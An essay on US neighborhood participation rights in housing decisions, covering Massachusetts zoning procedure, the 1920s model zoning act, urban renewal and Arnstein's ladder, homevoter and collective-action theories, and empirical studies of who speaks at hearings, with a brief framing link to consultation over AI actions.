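# Neighborhood participation rights as incumbent vetoes over housing, and the case of consultation over AI actions

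## How neighbors gained a right to be heard on housing, 1922 to 1979

Neighborhood participation rights are legal entitlements that let people near a proposed building learn of it before officials decide, comment on it and, in some cases, delay or block it. In the United States, they developed alongside zoning, the local rules that divide a town into districts and set the permitted uses, building heights and yard sizes in each. States and cities began requiring hearings on zoning in the 1920s. Governments added further rights in the 1960s and 1970s, after slum clearance and highway building had pushed many poor residents out of their homes.

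Critics argue that these rights now let incumbents, the people who already have homes in a place, veto housing for people who would like to move there. Defenders reply that without these rights, officials and developers would again make decisions without consulting residents. The dispute also bears on the newer question of whether people should have a right to be consulted before an AI system does something that affects them. The effect of such a right would depend on who showed up to use it, as it does with housing hearings.

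### One apartment building, two routes

Massachusetts is a good example because its zoning act, Chapter 40A of the General Laws, lays out the procedure almost day by day. If a developer wants to put thirty apartments on a lot in a Massachusetts town, what happens to the proposal depends on a choice the town made when it wrote its zoning code.

When the zoning code allows a building by right, no board holds a hearing on whether it should be built. *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 1A* defines development "as of right" as development that needs no special permit, variance, zoning amendment, waiver or other discretionary approval. The developer submits drawings, an inspector checks them against the written rules on height, yards and parking, and if the plans comply, the inspector must issue the permit. A neighbor can still claim that the inspector misread the code, first before the town's board of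 appeals and then in court. But the town can't refuse the permit because the street is already crowded unless a rule makes crowding a reason for refusal.

Now suppose the code requires a special permit for apartments. A local board uses its judgment to grant the permit, refuse it or attach conditions, a process called discretionary review. A developer who wanted to build four stories where the code allows three would need a different discretionary approval, called a variance. A variance excuses an owner from a rule when unusual features of the lot would make strict enforcement an unnecessary hardship.

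After a developer files a special permit application with the town clerk, the town must give notice of the hearing under *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 11*. It must advertise in a newspaper in two successive weeks, starting at least fourteen days before the hearing, post the notice in the town hall, and send it by mail or electronically to "parties in interest". Most of these are abutters, meaning owners of land that touches or lies very near the site.

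Then the board holds a public hearing, where it must let people speak before it decides. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 9* (the General Court is the state legislature) gives the board 65 days from the filing to hold it. The Town of Webster's *Special Permits*, a chart of the process, shows that a hearing may continue over several meetings. The Town of North Reading's *How often will an abutter get a certified mail notification* says that the town writes to abutters only once, before the first session, and that anyone who missed it must call the planning department to learn the next date.

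After the hearing the board has 90 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats the permit as granted. Approval usually takes more than a simple majority. A five-member board needs four votes in favor, so two members can block a project. A three-member board must be unanimous, so one member can. The Massachusetts legislature has lowered the requirement to a simple majority for some housing, including apartments within half a mile of a station if at least a tenth of them are affordable under long-term restrictions.

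A neighbor who loses can sue. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 17* allows twenty days from the filing of the decision, even for people who never spoke at the hearing. The plaintiff must present credible evidence of a measurable injury to a private legal interest, and the injury must be "special and different" from what everyone else suffers. A judge may require a bond of up to $250,000 if the harm from delay outweighs the burden of the bond on the plaintiff. The developer may build under the special permit during the suit but risks an order to undo the work, so even a suit with poor prospects can delay a building that the board has approved.

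The three time limits add up to 175 days if the hearing ends the night it opens and there is no lawsuit or agreed extension.

The process is even longer if the code forbids apartments on the lot altogether, because the developer must ask the town to rezone it, which requires separate hearings. In many places, nearby owners can also file a protest petition, a written objection that raises the number of council votes needed to approve the rezoning. In Massachusetts, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5* now requires the petition to come from owners of half the affected or adjacent land, a far higher share than the first zoning laws required.

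A neighbor's rights in all this form a ladder, on which each rung gives more power over the outcome than the one below.

| Right | What it lets a neighbor do | In the case of the thirty apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn of the plan before officials decide | Letter, newspaper notice and posting before the hearing |
| Comment | Put an opinion to the people deciding | Speaking at the special permit hearing |
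| Delay | Lengthen the wait for a usable permit | Extra hearing sessions; a suit filed within twenty days |
| Veto | Stop the project | No legal power to do so, but pressure may sway enough board members, or the developer may give up |

A consultation right gives neighbors only notice and a chance to comment. A protest petition is stronger than a power to delay but weaker than a veto, because the council still decides but approval is harder to win. By-right approval removes most of these powers over a particular building, so the argument happens earlier, when the town adopts its rules.

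### The model act of the 1920s

The hearing and the protest petition both appear in a short model statute that the federal government drafted for the states. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, appointed the drafting committee in 1921. Its members included lawyers, engineers, housing specialists, the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted and a former president of the national association of real estate boards. The first version came out in mimeograph in August 1922. The revised text, the Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), includes the committee's notes on nearly every phrase, so readers can see what the drafters thought they were doing.

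Section 4 required a public hearing before any zoning rule or district boundary could take effect, with at least fifteen days' published notice and a chance for "parties in interest and citizens" to be heard. The committee explained in a note that it added "and citizens" so that any person could speak, not only owners whose property a rule might harm. In another note, it said that people needed the notice period to study a proposal and "make their opposition manifest". So from the start, the drafters pictured the hearing largely as a place to object.

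Section 5 also let landowners make later changes to the rules harder to pass. If the owners of 20 percent or more of the land in any one of three groups signed a protest, the change needed the votes of three-fourths of all members of the local legislature. The groups were the lots inside the proposed change, the lots immediately behind it, and the lots directly across the street. On a council of nine, a protest raised the requirement from five votes to seven. Three members could then block the change by voting against it or by being absent, because the act counted all members, not only those present.

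The fraction was a share of land area, so one owner with a fifth of the land in one of those strips could trigger the higher vote alone, while a building full of tenants could not trigger it at all. The committee had thought about fairness among owners. Earlier laws had counted feet of street frontage, which gave owners of corner lots two votes, and measuring by area fixed that. Tenants are not mentioned in the discussion. The stated reason for the clause was stability. According to the notes, zoning had to be changeable or it would become a strait-jacket, but an ordinance that a bare majority could rewrite against the wishes of affected owners would be worth little. The act also required towns to zone with a view to conserving the value of buildings, an early sign of the financial motive that later writers treated as central.

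Both sections concerned rules, not single buildings. Section 7 covered individual cases by letting towns create a five-member board of adjustment to grant variances and "special exceptions". Any person aggrieved by an official's decision could appeal to the board, and the appeal normally froze the work in question until the board ruled. Four of the five members had to agree before the board could overturn an official or side with an applicant. Any taxpayer then had thirty days to petition a court, and did not have to show the special injury that Massachusetts now requires. Neighbors could thus delay building in the 1920s. If a town made apartments a special exception, the public argument was over each new apartment building instead of the zoning map.

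By 1925 nineteen states had used the model in whole or in part, and by January 1926 at least 425 municipalities, with more than half the country's urban population, had zoning. Some legislatures copied the model closely. A Maryland text in the Maryland State Archives repeats the protest clause and sets the distance, which the model left blank, at 100 feet.

### Clearance, and the demand for a say

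None of this did much for a tenant whose whole street was due for demolition. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government gave cities money to buy districts they judged blighted, clear them and pass the land to new developers, a program that became known as urban renewal. Boston leveled most of its West End, a working-class neighborhood, at the end of the 1950s and displaced several thousand people. Highway departments were also building interstates through city neighborhoods, and the opposition became known as the "freeway revolts". Its first major success came in San Francisco, where the Board of Supervisors voted in 1959 against most of the freeways planned for the city. Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts halted most new highway building around Boston in 1970.

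In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick trace later participation rules to this history. They write that after the excesses of urban renewal and a long period of pro-growth politics, local governments created institutions to restrain developers and strengthen neighborhood and environmental interests.

Renewal agencies had citizens' committees. Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation in a federal urban program, wrote that housing officials invited members of the local elite to sit on them, and that at the meetings it was the officials who educated and persuaded the citizens. Subcommittees on minority groups, which were supposed to protect Black residents, were mostly names on a letterhead. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, noted that federal guidelines openly listed public relations among the committees' functions.

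Against that background, the case for participation is strong. Officials could take people's homes, and they used this power on residents who often owned no property, had little influence at city hall and could not argue with planners in technical terms. Demolition is also nearly irreversible, because a city cannot reassemble a scattered neighborhood even if someone later offers a better argument. Elections were a poor safeguard. Daniel Patrick Moynihan had argued that city councils already represented the community. Arnstein answered with Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, which had 450,000 people (as many as Cincinnati), one high school and more than 8,000 abandoned buildings.

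Residents also knew things that planners did not. In Denver, planners saw local shopkeepers overcharging the poor and concluded that residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and were often the only places nearby that would. As Arnstein tells it, the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of an education program. A survey would probably have missed this, because the planners would have written the questions.

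Congress took up the idea in the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the main law of President Lyndon Johnson's war on poverty. The act's Community Action Program paid for local antipoverty agencies and called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. It was the first large federal program to make neighborhood involvement a formal part of how it distributed money in cities.

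A year later Paul Davidoff, a planner with a law degree, argued that where to put a road or a housing project is a political choice that technical analysis cannot settle. Yet most cities had a single plan, drawn up by one agency, which the public could only accept or reject. In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, Davidoff (1965) proposed that groups outside government present rival plans, each prepared by a planner who would argue for the client much as a lawyer does. The agency would have to compete for support, its critics would have to offer alternatives as well as objections, and cross-examination would expose the bias in each side's figures.

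Davidoff thought being heard was not enough. People also had to understand the reasons for a proposal and be able to answer it in technical terms, so someone had to pay for their experts. He thought organizations of low-income families needed this help most, and looked to antipoverty funds for part of the money. But any interest group could use his method, including a prosperous homeowners' association that could hire an advocate without a grant.

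In her 1969 article, Arnstein drew on her experience of the federal programs to criticize them harshly. She defined participation as the redistribution of power to "have-not" citizens, and ranked the practices called participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, were ways of managing people. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because residents might hear and speak but officials kept the decision. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, gave citizens increasing degrees of real power. She placed public hearings on the fourth rung, consultation, with attitude surveys and neighborhood meetings, and wrote that people who attended them had merely "participated in participation".

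Arnstein's example of the abuse was a meeting in New Haven about Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. About 300 residents came and asked why the city had drafted its grant proposal without them. Officials told them that the meeting was itself participation in planning, and took a show of hands on whether people favored a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to organize against the city's application. This won them five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences. Arnstein called that a veto and approved of it. She reported that only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities had shared power to any significant degree, nearly always because angry residents had forced them to.

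Arnstein's argument thus pushed reformers up the ladder, past comment toward a power to block. The argument depended on giving power to people who lacked it, which was hard to arrange even in programs for the poor. A federal staff study in 1968 found that most Model Cities agencies were not working with groups that truly represented their neighborhoods. Participants came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest residents. The finding concerned the agencies' choice of partners as well as who volunteered, but it is an early report of a representation gap, a difference between those who speak and the population they come from.

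### From threatened tenants to settled owners

Unlike in New Haven, most suburban hearings were about a builder's proposal to add homes to a neighborhood, not demolish it. The people with the most to lose from a refusal were future buyers and tenants, many of whom lived elsewhere and could not have known that the vote affected them.

*Massachusetts General Laws c.40A § 11* requires that notice of a zoning hearing go to the applicant, local planning boards, abutters, owners of land directly across a street, and abutters of the abutters within 300 feet of the site. The town takes the neighbors' names from the property tax list. A landlord who lives in another state therefore gets a notice, but a tenant in that landlord's house, thirty feet from the proposed building, does not, and neither does a family across town looking for an apartment. The tenant and the family may attend the hearing if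 they happen to see the advertisement. The rule does not prove that owners will dominate the hearing, but it does give them individual notice that others lack. A July 2026 amendment let towns send the notice electronically but left the list of recipients tied to landownership.

During the 1970s, environmental law gave opponents of new housing another way to challenge it. California passed its Environmental Quality Act in 1970, and in 1972 the state's supreme court extended it to private projects that needed a public permit. Housing developments now required environmental study, and opponents could sue if they thought a study was inadequate.

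Bernard Frieden, a professor of city planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the result in *The Environmental Protection Hustle* (1979). He studied disputes over new housing around San Francisco and argued that procedures adopted in the name of the environment were protecting the comfort of established suburbs. Residents kept their open views and low densities, while families of ordinary means paid more for a house or went without one. He also doubted that the environment gained much, since homes refused near the city tended to be built farther out, where people drove more. Frieden did not dispute that some land deserved protection. But his evidence consisted of case histories of projects that had met opposition, which cannot show how many others went through without a fight or whether the people who spoke at hearings represented their towns.

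## Why homeowners were expected to dominate hearings, 1965 to 2018

Frieden described suburban residents stopping homes that other families wanted, but he said less about why those residents came to meetings while the families, who were often far more numerous, stayed away. Economists and political scientists had offered an explanation well before anyone counted the speakers at hearings. People take part in politics when they individually have a lot at stake, and in a housing dispute most of those people live near the proposed homes.

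### A few large losses against many small gains

The basic argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will organize to pursue it. If a group wins something that benefits all its members, each one benefits whether or not he helped, and one person's effort seldom changes the outcome. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Olson wrote that unless a group is small, or its members are forced to help or rewarded for helping, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests." The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

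Small groups do better because each member's share of the benefit can be large enough to justify the effort. A few people who each lose a lot can defeat many people who each gain a little, even if the gains are larger in total. New apartments fit this pattern if they lower rents slightly across a city but bring noise, shade and traffic to one street.

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published a calculation of when a person will vote. Adapted to a public hearing, it says that a person attends if

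B + D > C

B is the expected benefit, which is what the person would gain or avoid losing if the decision went their way, multiplied by the chance that attending changes the decision. D is a sense of duty, or the satisfaction of taking part whatever the result. C is the cost of attending, including the evening, travel, child care and the time it takes to find out about the hearing.

Suppose a proposed building would cost each of forty neighbors $5,000 and save each of 20,000 renters elsewhere in the city $50. Attending the hearing costs $100 and gives a person a 5 percent chance of changing the result. Nobody feels a duty to attend, so D is zero.

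| | Neighbors | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40 | 20,000 |
| Effect of the building on each | Loss of $5,000 | Gain of $50 |
| Expected benefit of attending (5 percent of the stake) | $250 | $2.50 |
| Cost of attending | $100 | $100 |
| Attends? | Yes | No |
| Total effect on the group | Loss of $200,000 | Gain of $1,000,000 |

The board sees forty opponents and no supporters, although the building would leave the city's residents $800,000 better off overall. If each of the 20,000 renters paid the neighbors $10, the payments would cover the neighbors' entire loss and every renter would still be $40 ahead. But collecting the money would be a large job, and no renter has enough at stake to take it on.

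The people who would live in the building are even harder to get to a hearing, because nobody yet knows who they are. If a home there would be worth $5,000 to a family, but only one in a hundred families looking for a home will get one, each family's expected gain is just $50. Some of these families live in other towns and cannot vote for the officials who will decide. They also don't receive the mailed notice that lowers C for an abutter.

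These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 1 percent of the renters felt a duty to attend worth $100, 200 renters would come and outnumber the neighbors five to one. Riker and Ordeshook needed D, the duty term, to explain why millions of people vote despite having almost no chance of deciding an election. But an analyst who chooses D after seeing who attended can make the rule fit any audience, so the rule predicts little without separate evidence of who feels the duty.

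Neighbors also have a free-riding problem. A 5 percent chance of changing the result is a high estimate for the fortieth person to make the same complaint. If the chance falls below 2 percent, the expected benefit drops below $100 and that neighbor is also better off staying home. Unlike scattered renters, though, neighbors can overcome this problem because they know one another, can share the work, and notice who did not come.

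Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, use a similar comparison of benefits and burdens to study city council meetings. They point out that a city could change who attends by changing the agenda or how hard meetings are to access. Access is easier to adjust because councils have limited choice over what they must discuss.

Developers pose a bigger problem for Olson's argument. A developer is a single firm with perhaps millions of dollars at stake, so its interest is more concentrated than any neighbor's. By Olson's reasoning, developers should usually win, and for decades they did. In *The Rise of the Homevoters*, Fischel (2016) describes zoning before 1970 as fairly permissive and explains that developers could manage opposition by negotiating with local officials. The sociologist Harvey Molotch called the coalition behind them the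 "growth machine".

After the Second World War, the Levitt company wanted the town of Hempstead, on Long Island, to drop its rule that houses must have basements, so that it could build the original Levittown quickly on concrete slabs. Some neighbors objected. Levitt packed a hearing with veterans looking for homes, the local newspaper campaigned for the project, and the town granted almost everything the company asked for. Here the likely future residents did attend, because a firm with a great deal to gain had organized them, so something else has to explain why neighbors later began to beat developers.

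### The house as an uninsured investment

In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), William Fischel, a Dartmouth College economist who also served on his town's zoning board, explained homeowners' involvement in local government by comparing them to shareholders in their town. Good schools raise the price of a house, and unpleasant surroundings lower it. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but most families have one house in one place, so they watch local government closely and "vote their homes".

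Fischel saw many benefits in homeowners' concern for house values. Owners without children, for example, will support good schools because the next buyer may have children. According to *Homes Rule*, Fennell's (2002) review, the book's central claim is that this concern leads to more efficient decisions than a higher level of government would make. In an interview for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Faculty Profile*, Fischel accepted that the concern can go too far. He said that opposition that is rational for one community's homeowners might not be rational for the wider region.

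In *Why Are There NIMBYs?* (the acronym stands for "not in my backyard"), Fischel (2001) traces part of the theory to a hearing he chaired in Hanover, New Hampshire, in 1997. A developer planned about a dozen houses on very large lots. They would be better than the existing houses and out of the neighbors' sight. The developer needed the board's permission only to run driveways across some small streams, and his drainage plans exceeded the recommended standard. Neighbors objected anyway, warning of floods and damage to the character of the area.

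Fischel knew one of the objectors and thought him too sensible to believe that the project was likely to hurt him. He concluded that the man was worried about an unlikely bad outcome, such as a flooded yard. The man's house made up nearly all of his wealth outside his retirement savings, and he could insure it against fire but not against a loss in value caused by changes in the neighborhood.

An owner may have reason to oppose a project that will probably make the house more valuable, because the spread of possible results matters as well as the average. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of adding $5,000 to the value of a house and a 10 percent chance of taking off $30,000. On average the owner gains $1,500. An investor with a small share in each of a hundred such houses, all near different projects, would welcome those odds, because the gains and losses would largely even out. A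 family with one house bears the whole gain or loss, and might pay to avoid the gamble. The amount it would pay is part of B.

Data on household wealth and voting fit this account. Fischel cites work by Joseph Tracy, Henry Schneider and Sewin Chan, who found that the typical American household in 1995 had 66 percent of its assets in real estate and none in company shares. He also cites evidence that homeowners voted 50 percent more than renters in municipal elections. Landlords often had more dollars at risk than homeowners, but they could divide the ownership of a building among many investors, and Fischel had rarely seen them object. He was drawing on ten years on a zoning board and a long interest in other land disputes, and admitted that he had no figures.

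If lack of insurance causes the opposition, insurance ought to reduce it. But the policy would be hard to write, because it would have to pay the difference between what a house sold for and what it would have sold for without the new development, and nobody can observe what that other price would have been. An insurer can establish that a fire happened, but a low sale price could result from the new building, a worse school, a recession or something else. Some neighborhoods in the Chicago area offered home-equity "assurance" to deter panic selling when the racial makeup of an area changed, but it covered only the price in dollars, so owners could lose value to inflation without being compensated.

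Insured neighbors might also stop paying attention. Once they had their policies, a developer could switch to a more profitable layout that was worse for the street, and officials would hear no complaint. For this reason, Fischel thought some opposition was useful. Neighbors often know about local conditions that officials miss. He wanted to reduce the extra opposition that comes from fear of risk.

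The theory does not explain why homeowners gained power when they did, since a house was no easier to insure in 1955, when they were mostly losing to developers. In his 2016 paper, Fischel argued that inflation in the 1970s made the difference by turning houses into a much better investment. Housing rose from about 21 percent of household net wealth in 1970 to 30 percent in 1979. Owners had more to protect, and environmental laws gave them ways to challenge projects that a town council friendly to developers had already approved. One Boston-area developer complained, "Paradoxically, I sell to people who become my enemies." Once families bought a new house, they no longer needed more homes to be built and had their own to protect.

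Whether nearby building lowers the value of a house is less certain. Fischel cites many studies showing that house prices respond to schools, crime, congestion, air pollution and open space, but these studies do not establish that an apartment building makes the surroundings worse. The effect may also reverse over a short distance. One study he cites found that high-rise offices lowered the value of houses very close by and raised the value of those a little farther away. In the newsletter essay *The Homevoters Hypothesis, Revisited*, Resnikoff describes the effects of apartments and looser zoning on home values as mixed, and notes that affordable housing has sometimes increased the value of nearby single-family houses.

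The $5,000 loss in the example of the forty neighbors is therefore an assumption that may hold for some buildings but not others. Evidence that the average loss is zero would not necessarily refute Fischel's theory, since it concerns the risk of a loss. But this also makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any objection, however far-fetched, can be explained as fear of an unlikely event. A fairer test would compare otherwise similar owners who face different amounts of risk, perhaps because only some have insurance.

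Testimony at hearings does not settle what motivates homeowners either. They rarely mention money. Fischel thinks this is because it sounds selfish, while talk of traffic or schools brings in other residents and gives officials a better reason to agree. He may be right, but someone who simply hates traffic would say the same things, and so would someone who dislikes the kind of people who might move in. Fischel acknowledged that snobbery and racism could lie behind some opposition.

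Homeowners may also attend hearings for reasons unrelated to the price of their house. McCabe (2013), in *Are Homeowners Better Citizens?*, notes that research finds owners participate more in civic life than renters but leaves the cause unclear. Owners may become attached to a place after living there for years. Fischel doubted this explanation because, in his experience, newcomers were at least as quick to object as longtime residents.

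### Renters in expensive cities

Fischel had seldom seen tenants oppose new housing, and by his theory they had little reason to, since they own no home that could lose value. In *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018), the political scientist Michael Hankinson tested this by combining a national survey of more than 3,000 people with an exit poll of 1,660 San Francisco voters. An earlier working paper with the same title, Hankinson (2017), gives the design and figures in detail.

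The national survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents saw pairs of imaginary buildings proposed for their own town and chose one from each pair. The buildings varied at random in seven ways: distance from the respondent's home, height, number of units, the share of units that low-income residents could afford, the current use of the land, whether the occupants would rent or own, and what local people thought of the plan. Because of this, Hankinson could measure how much distance alone changed the chance that people picked a building. He used two miles as the neutral distance because even people in very rural places told him in pilot interviews that a building that far away would not bother them (*Supplementary Online Appendix*).

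Homeowners disliked having the buildings close. If all the homes were market-rate, meaning sold or let without subsidy, homeowners' support was 8 percentage points lower for a building an eighth of a mile away, about a two-minute walk, than for one two miles away. The drop was 12 points if some of the homes were affordable to low-income residents. Renters as a whole did not mind market-rate buildings nearby, and slightly preferred having partly affordable ones close.

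In the most expensive fifth of cities, however, where average rents were above $2,247, renters' support for market-rate buildings dropped by 12 points when the building was close. These renters still favored a 10 percent increase in their town's housing as much as renters elsewhere did. Nationally, 59 percent of renters and 28 percent of homeowners favored that increase.

Hankinson argues that a tenant in one of the last affordable neighborhoods of an expensive city may oppose a new building nearby even while believing that more housing lowers rents. One building is too small to change rents much across the city, but it might lead the tenant's landlord to renovate and evict. The survey gives this some support, because opposition to nearby market-rate buildings was concentrated among renters who wanted prices in their city to fall.

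Under the attendance rule, these renters can have reason to attend. A tenant who expects a new building to add $100 a month to the rent for two years has $2,400 at stake. With a 5 percent chance of changing the result, the expected benefit is $120, enough to justify giving up an evening worth $100 to the tenant. It was uncertain whether new buildings do raise rents on the same street, and Hankinson described the evidence as limited and partly anecdotal.

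In November 2015, Hankinson polled San Franciscans who had just voted on housing measures. One of these, Proposition I, would have stopped most new market-rate housing in the Mission District for at least eighteen months. In the poll, 84 percent of renters and 73 percent of homeowners said they would vote for 10 percent more housing in the city. Yet 62 percent of renters would have supported a similar ban in their own neighborhood, compared with 40 percent of homeowners. This 22-point gap shrank to 9 points after Hankinson accounted for demographic differences. Even among renters who wanted more housing citywide, 52 percent favored a ban near home.

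Hankinson used a thought experiment to show why this matters. Two cities have identical residents, who want more housing overall but not near themselves. One city holds a single vote on whether to build more, and the measure passes. The other lets each neighborhood decide on the homes proposed for it, and every neighborhood refuses, so the city builds too little. A public hearing on one site is more like the neighborhood decision, because the people who attend come to discuss a building near them. If he is right, getting more renters to attend would not necessarily increase support for market-rate housing in an expensive city.

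Hankinson's surveys were limited because they recorded opinions about mostly hypothetical projects, and choosing between two buildings on a screen takes less effort than going to a meeting. The result for expensive cities also depended on the question. When the survey asked about a ban on all new housing in the respondent's neighborhood, renters' answers did not vary significantly with the city's rents. Hankinson thought this was because a total ban would stop affordable homes too. In San Francisco, 55 percent of the voters in his sample had supported Proposition I, compared with 43 percent of the city's voters, so the 62 percent figure for renters may be too high. The working paper also did not measure whether giving neighborhoods more power reduced housing construction.

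### From comment to veto

This matters because neighbors can do more than give an opinion. Hankinson found that seven of the twenty largest American cities had formal neighborhood bodies that regularly reviewed land-use changes, though all of their votes were advisory. He wrote that such bodies still bargain with developers, who often shrink their projects or lose them altogether. Objectors can bring this about by delaying a project and raising its cost.

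A developer might need a special permit for a building of a hundred homes. At the first hearing, neighbors say that it will bring too much traffic. The board members are not traffic engineers, so they postpone the decision and ask the developer for a study. At the next hearing, the neighbors complain about the height. To win over a doubtful board member, the developer removes a floor and twenty homes. If the land cost $5 million, the land cost per home rises from $50,000 to $62,500. The new drawings may also need another round of review.

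Even after the board approves the project, banks may hesitate to lend while a neighbor's appeal is pending, and sometimes a threat to sue is enough to make them hesitate. Fischel describes how, after 1970, states added second reviews of local zoning decisions and more objectors gained the right to challenge them, so developers could no longer count on building once they had won over the town council.

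If a developer has $20 million tied up in the project and money costs 8 percent a year, either in loan interest or in returns investors could have earned elsewhere, a year of delay costs $1.6 million, or $16,000 for each of the hundred homes. At that rate, the 175 days of the Massachusetts permit timetable would cost about $767,000 before any lawsuit. The state's maximum bond of $250,000 would cover less than two months of delay.

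A developer certain to win a year-long case could therefore still save money by settling for less than $1.6 million, before counting lawyers' fees. The settlement might be a cash payment, a smaller building or a promise to leave part of the site empty.

The $20 million figure is high for the early stages, though. Before a hearing, a developer may have paid only for drawings and an option to buy the land. With $2 million tied up, a year's delay costs $160,000, or $1,600 per home. An objector has more bargaining power after the developer has bought the site and arranged the financing, which is one reason a lawsuit late in the process can achieve more than a comment made early on.

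Developers can anticipate all of this and decide not to apply. Suppose a project would earn $3 million if approved, before the cost of review. The review will take a year and cost $1.6 million whatever the outcome, and the chance of approval is one in two. The expected return is $1.5 million minus $1.6 million, a loss of $100,000, so a sensible developer looks for another site. The neighbors have stopped the project without writing a letter or attending a meeting. The town has no record of an application, so a researcher who counted rejected permits would miss the project.

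## The first counts of who speaks and what they say, 2017 to 2021

Fischel drew on his years on a zoning board to describe who objects to new housing, and Hankinson asked people about mostly hypothetical buildings. Neither had counted the people who spoke at real hearings. Einstein and two other political scientists at Boston University did so using the minutes of Massachusetts planning and zoning boards. They circulated the first version of their paper in August 2017, and *Perspectives on Politics* published it online in October 2018. They also released their data so that others could check the results.

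### Three thousand speakers in 97 towns

The Massachusetts open meeting law requires public bodies to keep minutes that summarize the discussion of each subject. Most cities and towns around Boston take this to include the name and address of every member of the public who speaks. Einstein and colleagues downloaded the minutes that 97 of these places, excluding Boston, had posted for 2015 to 2017. They kept only the minutes of hearings on projects of more than one home, from an apartment added to a family's house to developments with hundreds of units.

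Everything a person said about one project at one meeting counted as a single comment, so someone who came back the next month to speak about the same project counted twice. Coders then marked each comment as support, opposition or neutral. "I'm worried about traffic" counted as opposition because of its negative tone. A plainly worded question, such as how the building would affect wildlife, counted as neutral even if the speaker was probably hostile. In a reliability check, the coders always agreed on the stance.

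The researchers looked up the speakers in the state's voter file, which gives each registered voter's age, sex, party, registration date and voting history. Because the minutes contained many misspellings, they used software that accepts near matches on name and address, then checked the results by hand. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers. They rejected ten matches because more than one voter fit the speaker, most often a father and son with the same name and address.

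| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in, 2010 to 2016 | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Registered Democrats | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| Registered Republicans | 11.2% | 11.1% |

Speakers were nearly eight years older than other voters and had voted almost twice as often, but their party registration was about the same. Over the three years, only about one in 630 registered voters was among the matched speakers.

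These traits overlap, since older people tend to vote more and move less. When Einstein and colleagues considered them together, voting stood out. Their estimates imply that someone who voted in every election had about nine times the odds of speaking as an otherwise similar person who never voted. Being ten years older raised the odds by only about 5 percent. Women's odds were about a third lower than those of similar men.

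The comparison leaves out people who were not registered to vote, including noncitizens, so the gap between speakers and all residents may be wider than the gap between speakers and voters.

The voter file also does not record who owns a home, so the researchers searched property deeds for the 85 people who had spoken in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 22 percent of these speakers and 39 percent of the town's residents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference among 85 people, but data from one town cannot establish how large the difference is across the other 96.

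The researchers had no data on individual speakers' income or race either. Many speakers mentioned careers in law, engineering or architecture, and a man in Foxborough had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. These details suggest that speakers were wealthier than their neighbors, but this is an inference, because people with professional credentials have more reason to mention their jobs than other speakers do.

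### What the boards heard

Of all the comments, 63 percent opposed the project, 14.6 percent supported it and 22.8 percent were neutral. Excluding neutral comments, about four in five were opposed. These figures describe what board members heard over three years of hearings. The share of projects that met opposition could be quite different, because one disputed building can draw dozens of comments while another draws a single neighbor supporting a friend's request for a variance.

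About 17 percent of commenters spoke at more than one meeting, and 45 people made at least five comments each. People who commented more often were somewhat more likely to be opponents.

Traffic came up in 23 percent of the opposing comments, the environment in 19 percent, and flooding and safety in about 15 percent each. Home values and city finances, which the coders grouped together, were not among the ten most common reasons, so at most about 7 percent of opposing comments mentioned them. That fits Fischel's observation that homeowners seldom talk about money at hearings.

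Some comments gave the boards information they could use. A man in Reading said that homes on one road already had serious water problems and that the proposed rain gardens would not work. Other comments were about who might move in. A man in Beverly, where 83 percent of residents are white, complained that a new building would make the city look like Chelsea, where 62 percent are Latino. He then asked whether the board could bar tenants who used federal rent vouchers. About one in ten opposing comments mentioned neighborhood character. Einstein and colleagues thought some of these comments might be racially coded but found that most made no explicit link to race.

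Projects built by right are missing from the data because they do not go before these boards. The researchers also left out people who spoke about changes to the zoning code. Their results therefore apply to projects that needed an exception or a permit, which may be the most likely to annoy neighbors.

### A vote on a law and comments on a building

To test whether most people in these towns shared the opposition to new housing voiced at hearings, Einstein and colleagues used a 2010 referendum on repealing Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning to build affordable housing. The law applies in towns where less than 10 percent of homes are affordable, and at least 20 to 25 percent of the homes in a project must carry long-term affordability restrictions.

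The repeal failed, with 42 percent of the vote statewide. In the towns the researchers studied, 56 percent of voters chose to keep the law, but only about 15 percent of comments at hearings supported new housing. In Cambridge, where support for the law was strongest, 80 percent voted to keep it, but only 40 percent of comments favored the proposed homes. Supportive comments fell short of half in all 70 towns with at least ten comments.

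The researchers considered this a tough test because earlier research had found affordable housing less popular than market-rate housing. If so, a referendum on housing in general might have shown an even larger gap.

But the people at the hearings differed from the voters in two ways: they were a small, self-selected group, and they were responding to a different question. Suppose x is the percentage of voters in these towns who would have supported the actual projects. The gap of 41 points then has two parts:

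56 − 15 = (56 − x) + (x − 15)

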